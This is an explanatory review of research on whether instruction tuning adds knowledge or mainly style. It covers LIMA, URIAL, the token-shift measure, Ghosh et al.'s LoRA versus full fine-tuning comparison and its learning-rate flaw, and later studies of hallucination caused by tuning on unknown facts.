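# Whether instruction tuning teaches style or knowledge (Ghosh et al., 2024)

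## How instruction tuning came to be seen as teaching format (2023)

Instruction tuning is the training step that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) reported that tuning with LoRA, a method that needs less compute than updating all of a model's weights, mainly teaches the model how to begin and phrase its answers. When they updated all the weights on the same data, the answers became less factual. They used open models from 2023, most of them small, and general-purpose open datasets. By "knowledge" they meant both factual information and the skill to carry out tasks. The idea that instruction tuning teaches format was about a year old by then. It came from three 2023 papers, one of which also supplied their measuring method.

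### Base models, full fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of raw text. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. A base model contains a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions, since documents often continue that way.

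Instruction tuning continues training the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, still by next-token prediction. For an instruction x and a response y, the trainer adjusts the weights to raise the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the response. Makers of commercial assistants usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes the model further toward responses that people prefer.

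Full fine-tuning is fine-tuning that updates all of the model's weights. Ghosh and colleagues call it "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning, a label that other papers use for any training on example responses. It is expensive at scale. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so every fully tuned version of it is another file of about 350 gigabytes. To avoid this, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation. They freeze each original weight matrix W, train two thin matrices A and B beside it, and add the product:

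W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r, the inner dimension, sets how many numbers the trainer can change. The constant α scales the addition. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the product is zero and the model is initially identical to the base model.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. Its rank-8 adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. These are ordinary settings. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same two numbers as its illustration, and Ghosh and colleagues also chose rank 8. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3. They also tested RoBERTa-base on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, where training 0.3 million weights with LoRA gave an average score of 87.2, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning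 of all 125 million. LoRA was therefore seen as a way to get the same results as full fine-tuning while training far fewer weights.

### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the view that tuning teaches format its name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all of its "knowledge and capabilities" in pre-training, and that alignment then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means tuning a model to behave as an assistant. A base model is trained on text by both forum trolls and patient experts and can continue a text in either manner; on this hypothesis, tuning determines which one users get. Zhou, Liu and colleagues reasoned that if this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

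The LIMA team (Zhou et al., 2023) put together 1,000 training examples, each a prompt with a response. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. The team wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts and responses in a consistent style, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were too short, too long or in the first person. In their own answers they kept to one tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. They then tuned LLaMA 65B, an open base model from Meta, on these examples alone, with no RLHF.

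Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. GPT-4's response was therefore better in the other 57% of cases. But LIMA did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model that the team had tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset.

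Smaller experiments supported this view. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on up to sixteen times as much Stack Exchange data, but ChatGPT graded its answers no more helpful. Filtering the data for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. The 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and adding just 30 raised the share of excellent turns in test chats from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples seem far too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so it could probably converse already.

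All of this evidence is indirect, though. A high win rate shows that people liked the responses, but people can like a response for its style. The hypothesis also did not define "knowledge" or "capabilities", and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) was still trying to define them.

### What the raters missed

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023), released the same month as LIMA, showed how badly such ratings can mislead. Several groups had tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs and claimed that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested this approach systematically, varying the base model from 1.5 to 13 billion weights and the training data from 0.3 to 150 million tokens. Their broad dataset contained about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, plus ChatGPT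 answers from other public sources. A second, narrow dataset had about 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

Crowd workers were impressed. They rated about 70% of the outputs of the imitation models as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The factual test gave a very different picture:

| Natural Questions score | Base model | Tuned on broad data | Tuned on narrow data |
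|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Tuning on the broad data lowered the models' scores on the test, even though it made their answers sound right. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily tuned one 81%, close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. The share of outputs that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. More imitation data barely changed the human ratings, while a larger base model improved both the ratings and the test scores.

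Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to draw out knowledge already in a model. They also warned that training a model on facts it lacks may teach it to guess, a concern that became important later.

Tuning on the narrow dataset did raise the score, by five to seven points, but some of that gain may also come from format. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, which favors a model that replies in two or three words over one that has picked up ChatGPT's habit of explaining. The authors attribute the losses from broad data to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The table is therefore good evidence that broad imitation adds no factual knowledge, but weaker evidence that it destroys any.

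### Comparing two models token by token

Neither paper had looked at where in a response the tuning takes effect. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, found a direct way to do so, and since Ghosh and colleagues reuse it, the steps matter:

1. Give the tuned model an instruction and let it write a full response by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token every time.
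2. At each position, feed the base model the instruction plus everything the tuned model has written up to that point.
3. Note the probability that the base model gives to the token the tuned model chose (the base probability) and that token's place in the base model's ranking (the base rank).
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if they agree completely and grows as they part.

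A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is above 3.

Take a made-up case with a vocabulary of four tokens. The user asks for the smallest breed of dog, and the tuned model is about to write its first token. It gives "Thank" a probability of 0.8 and the other three tokens 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04. The base model gives the same four tokens 0.05, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2. The tuned model writes "Thank", which has a base probability of 0.05 and comes fourth in the base model's ranking, so the position is shifted. For the divergence, multiply each tuned probability by the natural logarithm of its ratio to the base probability, and add up:

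KL(tuned ‖ base) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.25) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.2) ≈ 2.218 − 0.161 − 0.086 − 0.064 ≈ 1.91 nats

(A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.) The chosen token accounts for all of the divergence, and the other three slightly reduce it.

Real differences are often milder. In one example from Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-chat, the assistant version of Meta's Llama 2, described the creators of Superman as comic book "artists and writers". For the first of those two nouns, it gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model gave "writers" 58% and ranked "artists" third at 13%. That ranking makes the position marginal, though either word would have been true.

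Across 1,000 instructions, 77.7% of the tokens in the tuned model's responses were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Lin and colleagues checked three pairs of models with 7 billion weights each, and only about 5 to 8% of positions were shifted in each pair. The tokens at those positions were mostly words like "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with words used to apologize or refuse. Facts appeared at other positions. For example, "Chihuahua" was unshifted in the response to a real version of the dog question. The two models also differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on.

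The method somewhat overstates how closely the base model matches the tuned model. At every position, the base model reads what the tuned model has already written, so agreement at the fortieth token does not mean that the base model would have produced the same token on its own. The method also counts every position equally, although a single early "cannot" may decide whether the rest is an answer or a refusal. The two models read the same text inside different prompt templates, which alone may produce some of the shift, but this opposite bias is a smaller problem.

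### URIAL: an assistant made by prompting

Lin and colleagues devised URIAL to test what a base model can do without guidance from a tuned model. URIAL is a fixed 1,011-token prompt, placed before the user's question, that contains general instructions and three worked examples in the style of a polite, well-organized assistant. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then graded the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety.

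With URIAL, the Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. The Llama 2 70B base model also beat its RLHF version, 4.74 to 4.67, but the weaker Llama 2 7B base model scored below its tuned version, 4.33 to 4.47. The style of the examples accounted for much of the score. With plain, terse answers in its examples, the Llama 2 7B base model averaged only 3.18. The researchers also found an apparent case of forgetting. Mistral's tuned model answered that Facebook had not changed its name, while the base model with URIAL correctly answered that the new name was Meta.

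URIAL is a weaker substitute for tuning than these scores suggest. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested it on MT-Bench, where every conversation includes a follow-up question. In all nine pairs of models, the tuned version had a higher average score than the base model with URIAL. The gap was widest on the follow-ups, for which URIAL offers no examples. They also traced part of URIAL's success to its decoding settings. With those settings and no examples, a later Mistral 7B base model scored 6.61 on the opening questions, against 7.00 with the full prompt. This result weakens the case for URIAL as a technique more than the case for the hypothesis, since a base model that follows instructions without examples must have learned to do so in pre-training.

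### The missing comparison

Nobody in 2023 had compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the token measure. Lin and colleagues used models already tuned by different developers, each with its own data and recipe, so they could not separate the effect of the training method from other differences between the models. Others had compared the two methods on task scores. For example, in *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) tuned more than 1,000 models and reported that low-rank adapters on a compressed model preserved the task performance of full fine-tuning.

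Two models can reach the same score even if training changed them in different ways. A method that trains 0.39% as many parameters as full fine-tuning might leave most token predictions unchanged because it can't alter the model much. The small shifts would then reflect the method more than instruction tuning itself. Ghosh and colleagues took Lin and colleagues' released code, tuned the same base models both ways, and measured the shift in each.

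## LoRA against full fine-tuning: the 2024 comparison and the learning-rate objection

Ghosh and colleagues used five base models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, Mistral 7B, and Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion. They used the 70B model in only some of the experiments because of its cost.

The data came from five open datasets. Alpaca has 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and MedInstruct has another 52,000 on medicine, made in a similar way. Dolly has 15,000 written by employees of the software company Databricks. LIMA has 1,000, and Tulu-V2-Mix combines 326,000 from about ten earlier collections.

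Ghosh et al. tested the models on 800 prompts from Lin and colleagues' test set, leaving out its 200 safety prompts, and added 216 medical prompts for some models. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. It received the prompt and the response but no reference answer, so the factuality scores reflect only GPT-4's assessment of what is true.

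Every run made three passes (epochs) through its data in batches of 32 examples, and LoRA had rank 8. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 5 × 10⁻⁵ in every run. Using the same value for both methods is probably the weakest part of the design.

### Which tokens changed

In the token-by-token comparison, the LoRA models' output mostly matched what the base model would have produced at the same point, and this hardly changed as the training set grew. The fully fine-tuned models differed from the base model far more. Larger models changed less under either method.

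Ghosh and colleagues then split each sentence of a response into its first 5% of tokens (two tokens in a 40-token sentence) and the remaining 95%. With LoRA, the divergence from the base model was high in the first part and then dropped sharply. With full fine-tuning, it dropped much less and stayed substantial to the end of the sentence. Consistent with this, the words at shifted positions were mostly openers such as "However" and style words such as "typically" for LoRA, but words of all kinds for full fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues had found that tuned models diverge most at the start of a response. Ghosh and colleagues found that, with LoRA, the divergence returns at the start of each sentence.

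The paper takes the large shift under full fine-tuning as a sign that the model has acquired new knowledge, in the broad sense of facts and skills. This reading is generous, because a model can also shift when it picks up different wording or when training damages it, and the token measure cannot distinguish these causes. The paper also suggests overfitting as one possible cause.

They also mention that the RLHF models in Lin and colleagues' study look more like LoRA models than fully tuned ones. Developers of such models presumably updated all the weights. If so, full updates do not have to produce large shifts, and something else about these runs caused them.

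### Scores and the effect of more data

LoRA had the higher factuality score in every pairing but one. The most informative results come from Tulu-V2-Mix, where the team trained on six different amounts of data:

| Factuality, by number of examples | 7B, LoRA | 7B, full | 13B, LoRA | 13B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 2.13 | 3.76 | 2.57 |
| 10,000 | 3.54 | 2.48 | 3.77 | 2.63 |
| 25,000 | 3.62 | 2.47 | 3.89 | 2.65 |
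| 50,000 | 3.67 | 2.45 | 3.96 | 2.67 |
| 150,000 | 3.66 | 2.59 | 3.93 | 2.77 |
| 326,000 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 4.05 | 3.33 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that scaling is "ineffective" for LoRA, and the gains from 326 times as much data are indeed small. They also stress that the 7B model scored higher with LoRA and 1,000 examples (3.48) than with full fine-tuning and all 326,000 (3.35).

But the full fine-tuning columns are more surprising. For the 7B model, the gap between the methods shrinks from 1.35 points to 0.37, mostly in the last step, where the data only about doubles. The 13B model makes a similar late jump. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training all the weights on such data steadily destroys knowledge. Ghosh et al. acknowledge in passing that full fine-tuning "may act as a knowledge enhancer at larger scales".

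Results on the other datasets are mixed. On MedInstruct, the fully tuned 7B model's score rose from 3.44 with 1,000 examples to 4.37 with 52,000, close to LoRA's 4.55. On Alpaca, its score fell from 2.46 to 2.07 over the same range, although its helpfulness rose.

According to the paper's text, a LoRA model trained on 1,000 general examples outperformed a model fully tuned on 52,000 medical ones, even on the medical test, but the paper's table contradicts this for the 7B models. The general LoRA model scores 4.35 for factuality and the medical model 4.37, and the medical model is also ahead on the other four qualities. The 70B scores do support the claim, but the five scores for the fully tuned 70B medical model are identical to those for the 13B one, to the second decimal, and so are the five LoRA scores for the same two sizes. At least one set of scores in each pair is probably a copying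 error.

Other entries in the tables also look doubtful. LoRA lost only one comparison, the 13B model tuned on 1,000 medical examples, and its scores there are identical to the 7B model's LoRA scores. Phi-1.5, fully tuned on 1,000 Alpaca examples, averages about 3.4 across the five qualities, but in a second table it scores no higher than 1.9 on any type of task. The general pattern still holds across dozens of other rows, but individual cells in these tables deserve little trust.

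The tables contain no untuned base model, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Showing "knowledge degradation" requires comparing a model before and after tuning, but these scores only compare models tuned in two ways. A fair baseline is difficult to set up because base models make poor assistants, though a prompt like URIAL could have provided one.

### Methods meant to improve tuning

The paper also tested three popular refinements. NEFTune adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the input during training. AlpaGasus asks ChatGPT to pick out the better Alpaca examples and keeps about 9,000. WizardLM has ChatGPT rewrite instructions to make them harder, which gave a set of 70,000. Ghosh and colleagues combined each with full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B and found that none did as well as plain LoRA on ordinary Alpaca:

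| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, LoRA | 3.36 | 3.42 |
| Alpaca, full | 2.57 | 2.07 |
| NEFTune, full | 2.45 | 2.47 |
| AlpaGasus, full | 3.02 | 3.10 |
| WizardLM, full | 2.87 | 2.65 |

The paper's section heading calls these methods "ineffective", which is too strong. AlpaGasus raised the factuality of full fine-tuning by a whole point. LoRA trained on the WizardLM data scored 3.79 for helpfulness and 3.68 for factuality, both clearly better than LoRA on Alpaca. NEFTune, the weakest of the three, improved factuality but slightly lowered the other four scores. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA, at these settings, made more difference than any of the three methods. If the full fine-tuning runs shared a fault, it affected all three methods too.

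Ghosh et al. also report that Meta's own chat versions of Llama 2 beat every model the team trained. This holds in their table for models of the same size, though their best 70B model scored slightly higher than Meta's 7B one. On the main test, Meta's 7B chat model scored 4.34 for factuality, compared with 4.25 for the team's best Llama 2 7B model, which used NEFTune on medical data, and 3.72 for its best LoRA version. Ghosh et al. attribute Meta's lead to RLHF or to a larger and better dataset. In either case, tuning the same base model can raise factuality scores much more than their LoRA runs did, so those runs don't show the limit of what tuning can achieve.

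### The Mistral runs

The main text covers only Llama 2 and says that the findings hold for the other models too. The appendix suggests otherwise for Mistral. Mistral 7B scored 4.29 for factuality after LoRA tuning on the 52,000 Alpaca examples, but 1.2 after full fine-tuning on the same examples. The lowest grade GPT-4 could give was 1. Fully fine-tuned Mistral scored between 1.11 and 1.87 on every dataset.

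Fully tuned Mistral scored 1.77 for clarity, against 4.88 with LoRA, and 1.04 for helpfulness, so it seems to have stopped producing usable text. A model that had only lost some facts would still write clear, wrong answers. The failure also came early. The version tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples scored only 1.58 for factuality after about 94 updates (three epochs in batches of 32). This looks much more like failed training than lost knowledge, and the usual explanation for such an early failure is a learning rate that is too high.

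### Why one learning rate cannot suit both methods

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning after searching for the best learning rate for each. They used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. The best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A formula fitted to 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8.

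Thinking Machines says it has no adequate theory for this figure, but LoRA's design partly explains why it tolerates larger steps. LoRA's matrix B starts at zero, so changing A does almost nothing at first, and the model learns faster only as B grows. For the same reason, short runs need an even higher rate. Thinking Machines suggests about fifteen times the full fine-tuning rate for runs of under 100 updates or so, based on what it calls anecdotal evidence. The 1,000-example runs of Ghosh and colleagues, at 94 updates, fall in that range.

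Suppose, for illustration, that the best rate for fully tuning some model is 2 × 10⁻⁵. The best LoRA rate would then be around 2 × 10⁻⁴. A shared rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is two and a half times too high for full fine-tuning and four times too low for LoRA. Both errors exaggerate the difference between the methods, because the fully tuned model moves too far from the base model and the LoRA model doesn't move far enough. A lightly trained model would also first learn whatever recurs across the training examples, and ways of opening a sentence recur far more often than any particular fact. The token results could therefore look much as they do even if the two methods behaved alike when each was trained at a suitable rate.

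This is an inference about the 2024 experiments, because the published scores don't show the best learning rates for these models. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ may have been about right for one of the two methods, but it is very unlikely to have been right for both. Ghosh and colleagues report trying ranks of 2, 4, 16 and 32, with no substantial change in performance, but they report no other learning rates. Varying the rank would not have revealed a learning rate that was too low. Schulman and colleagues found that, with the usual α/r scaling and a fixed α, LoRA models of different ranks learn almost identically early in training, so a learning rate that is too low for one rank is too low for the others.

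The ratio of ten comes from one standard setup, with α at 32, and may not hold in others. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that the best LoRA rate depends on how the adapter is initialized and on the scaling factor. As the rank rises, the best rate stays roughly the same in some configurations and falls proportionally in others. The 2024 paper does not give its α or list the matrices that carried adapters. The second omission matters because Thinking Machines got clearly worse results from adapters on the attention matrices alone, the placement that Hu and colleagues originally recommended.

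Thinking Machines' documentation, the *lora primer*, warns that people often make the mistake of keeping their full fine-tuning learning rate when they switch their code to LoRA.

Schulman and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning, each at its best learning rate, reached the same loss on small to medium instruction datasets. LoRA fell behind only when the data exceeded the adapters' capacity. This counts against the view that LoRA is inherently limited to learning openings and style, since a model that learned only those should predict the rest of the response less well than a fully tuned one. However, loss measures how well a model predicts responses someone else wrote, and Schulman and colleagues did not check whether the models' own answers were true. Their work therefore undermines the 2024 comparison but doesn't show what a fair one would have found about factuality.

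### Evidence that full fine-tuning does forget more

The main evidence for a real difference comes from Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and avoided the problem of a shared learning rate by choosing the best rate for each method. They measured forgetting by the average score on three existing tests of common sense and school science, with a lower score meaning more forgetting.

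After instruction tuning on code, the fully tuned model scored 0.414 and a rank-64 LoRA model scored 0.509. Further training on raw code gave a similar gap, with 0.545 for full fine-tuning and 0.617 for rank-256 LoRA. In mathematics, the scores were almost equal after sixteen epochs of instruction tuning, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for rank-256 LoRA. At the usual low ranks, LoRA also learned substantially less of the new subject. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning produces weight changes with a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical LoRA adapters, which may explain part of the difference.

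This supports the weaker half of the 2024 claim, that LoRA stays closer to the base model. It gives less support to the stronger half, because code and mathematics are very different from general chat data, and multiple-choice tests don't measure the factuality of free-form answers.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using RoBERTa, a small language model, on six classification tasks. LoRA forgot less even when the models had reached the same accuracy, which suggests that it doesn't forget less simply because it learns less.

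They also looked at the weights directly. Any matrix can be broken down into directions, called singular vectors, each with a number for its strength. The team compared the strongest directions in each tuned matrix with all the directions in the original, and called any that resembled none of the original ones intruder dimensions. LoRA models had many of these among their ten strongest directions, while fully tuned models had almost none; full fine-tuning had slightly adjusted the existing directions.

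By this measure, the fully tuned model keeps more of the original structure, the reverse of what the token comparison suggests. The intruder dimensions are also harmful. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled them down after training, the models recovered much of their ability to predict ordinary text and lost very little accuracy on the new task. LoRA's advantage was also unreliable, because with other choices of α and learning rate, LoRA models forgot more than fully tuned models with nearly the same task accuracy. LoRA also tended to do worse when the team trained a model on several tasks in a row.

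*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) goes further and attributes the result of Biderman and colleagues to their choice of learning rate. The best rate for learning a new task differs from the best rate for preserving old abilities, so testing each method at one rate shows only a single point on that trade-off. When the study used only the best rate for each method, it reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less. At lower rates, however, full fine-tuning could also learn less and forget less. Some fully fine-tuned version always beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) as pre-training.

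If that carries over to chat data, the low factuality scores in the 2024 paper could come largely from too high a learning rate. Repeating its full fine-tuning runs at several lower rates and grading the answers again would test this directly. Mistral would be the obvious model to start with, because a rate ten times lower should either prevent its collapse or rule out the simplest explanation for it.

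## Where false statements come from: the 2024 tracing study and experiments to 2026

Factuality scores measure how often a tuned model is wrong but don't identify the causes. Ghosh and colleagues propose two. A tuned model may copy the length and structure of its training answers without having the facts to fill them, and it may insert pieces of those answers where they don't belong. They call this kind of imitation "pattern copying". They define hallucination broadly, as any span of a response that is not factual or not useful.

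### Long training answers

The evidence for the first cause begins with response lengths. These are averages in tokens for fully tuned Llama 2 7B models:

| Training data | Training responses | Tuned model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 2,504 | 1,164 |
| LIMA-Simple | 523 | 542 |
| Dolly | 358 | 494 |
| Alpaca | 270 | 417 |

The order is the same in both columns. LIMA's long answers came largely from people who knew their subject, and a 7B model often lacks the knowledge to write at that length. When asked how the US states got their names, the LIMA model correctly said Washington was named after George Washington, but then said Oregon was named after the Orinoco River and Idaho after the Idaho potato. When asked what Kevlar consists of, it repeated a list of products until the answer broke off. Loops like this raise the average length, so the 1,164 tokens come only partly from imitating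 thorough answers.

As a remedy, Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's responses to what was helpful and factual, leaving code and summaries unchanged. They called the result LIMA-Simple. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the model trained on the original LIMA listed small breeds, including the Labrador Retriever, while the model trained on LIMA-Simple answered the Chihuahua. Human annotators compared the two models' answers across the test set, and the team reports significantly fewer hallucinations with the shorter data.

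The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper labels the models inconsistently. The table of GPT-4 scores lists the LIMA-Simple model as a LoRA model, while the human study describes both of its models as fully tuned. If the table is right, factuality rose from 2.94 with LoRA on the original LIMA to 3.16, a gain of 0.22. If the model was fully tuned, factuality rose from 2.32, a gain of 0.84. The paper's remark that the simplified model may lack depth fits only the LoRA reading, in which depth fell from 2.17 to 2.08.

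A shorter answer also contains fewer claims that could be false, so better scores don't mean the model retained more knowledge. The annotators also missed some errors in the long answers. They judged one response accurate even though it dated the first Superman cartoon to August 1941 instead of September and called a 1996 animated television series a film.

### Tracing errors to training examples

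For the second cause, Ghosh and colleagues first searched the training data for words at shifted positions, where the tuned model clearly departs from the base model. About 81% of the words that began with a shifted token appeared there. This figure means little by itself, because a large dataset contains most ordinary English words. A search for unshifted words would have provided a baseline.

The main study went further:

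1. Four annotators with doctorates in science or engineering marked every span in the responses that was not factual or not useful.
2. A text search found about 72% of the marked phrases in the training data. About 89% of the tokens in these phrases were shifted or marginal.
3. The annotators read the training examples that contained the phrases. If an example dealt with a concept similar to the one in the prompt, they counted it as the cause of the error.

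Ghosh et al. (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B models on LIMA and Dolly. They traced 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen phrases from the fully tuned models to a related training example, but only 13.9% of 500 phrases from the LoRA models.

Some individual cases are convincing. When asked for a template for a first-person LinkedIn profile summary, the model tuned on Dolly responded "I am a computer graphic specialist, game designer, developer" and called itself co-founder and COO of Studio Roqovan. Dolly contains a short biography of a game developer with the same occupations in the same order and the same position at the same studio. The model changed "he is" to "I am" and ran two sentences together. The biography gives the studio's former name and then says that the man was a lead artist, while the model wrote that the studio was "formerly known as a lead artist". It then repeated these claims several times.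 The studio's name is so rare that coincidence is very unlikely.

Other links are weaker. In a summary of a news story about slowing wage growth, a model wrote "Higher wages", which the annotators traced to a training example about the minimum wage. But the model could have learned that phrase almost anywhere in pre-training.

The study calls these links causal, but its design cannot establish that. The annotators looked for a source after they had seen the error, and "similar concept" is a loose standard. In one case, a fully tuned model answered that the smallest breed of dog is the Cheshire Cat, and the annotators traced this to a Dolly answer listing famous cartoon cats because both were about some form of animal. With 15,000 examples to choose from, a match this loose would often turn up by chance, and the paper reports no baseline for how often. Two authors also reviewed every response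 for what they call "consistency with expectations". It is also unclear how the annotators traced 87% of the sampled phrases to the data when only 72% of the marked phrases appeared in it. They may have sampled only phrases with a match, or accepted paraphrases.

The LoRA figure partly makes up for the missing baseline. The annotators used the same method on LoRA models, so if coincidence and loose judgment explained most of the links, the LoRA figure should also have been high. It was 13.9%, which suggests that much of the copying in the fully tuned models was real. This doesn't show that full fine-tuning always causes copying, because the fully tuned models were probably trained with too high a learning rate.

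A direct test would be to remove the biography from Dolly, train the model again and repeat the LinkedIn prompt. The team's closest test was to reword prompts so that they no longer shared a concept with the suspected source. One false answer was that Jim Henson created Superman, which the annotators traced to a Dolly answer about the creators of Sesame Street. The team replaced "created" with "credited" in the question, and the new answer was Chester Gould. The paper counts this as correct, but Gould created Dick Tracy, not Superman.

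Another rewording produced good evidence of copying, though not the kind the team wanted. A user asked for music to help with sleep, and the model gave general sleep advice from Dolly. After the annotators reworded the question, the model gave advice about dim lights and screens that nearly matched a different Dolly answer word for word.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offered a hypothesis for how such borrowing could arise. They analyzed how a single training update on one example changes the model's predictions on others. If the model processes two questions similarly, an update that makes an answer more likely for one can also make it more likely for the other. The model may then use a phrase or fact from the answer to one question when answering another.

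### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then tuned it on controlled mixes of known and unknown facts. Models that learned the unknown facts began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly.

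Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt this experiment with open models. Here "knowledge" means facts alone, and a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before tuning. The team asked the model simple questions based on Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in. They asked each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as highly known if the model was always right and unknown if it never was. They then updated all the weights of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model, on 8,000 facts of each kind, and tested it on highly known facts held out of the training data.

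In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, this accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%. When the team left the unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, ended 11 to 12 points lower when the data included unknown facts.

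Ghosh and colleagues attributed the loss of knowledge to full fine-tuning, but in this experiment full fine-tuning made the model lose well-known facts only when it also learned new facts from the data.

The results differed for facts the model knew less well. Accuracy on facts it got right only some of the time fell from 64% to 43% when the training data included unknown facts. For facts it almost never got right, training on known facts alone did more harm, cutting accuracy from about 16% to under 5%.

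### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model might learn to answer every question whether or not it knows the answer. It might run out of capacity and overwrite old facts. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly.

To separate these explanations, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Half of the experiments used names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. When it learned a million places with name-like labels, its accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points. With random identifiers, the drop was 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

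If lack of capacity were the cause, the losses would be similar in both cases. With 10,000 new facts, the drop was 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two kinds of mixed name, which had one or two pieces replaced by random ones, and 10.3 for fully name-like ones. The drop was larger for the kinds of invented name whose representations in the untuned model more closely resembled those of real cities.

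A simplified mathematical model explains why similarity could matter. Suppose the network stores facts in one matrix, which maps an internal representation k of each subject to a score for each possible answer. A training step on a new fact j, with answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by approximately

change = η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate, u_y and u_a are the output vectors of the two answers, and ū is the average output vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets are dot products. The last one measures how similar the new and old subjects are, and it scales the whole effect.

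For a made-up example, say the model scores Italy at 5 and Greece at 4 as the country for Milan. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece adds 2 to Greece's score for Bergadena. If the two cities have a similarity of 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 1.4 to 5.4, and the model now places Milan in Greece. With a similarity of 0.1, it rises only to 4.2, and the answer remains Italy. (The example leaves Italy's score unchanged for simplicity.)

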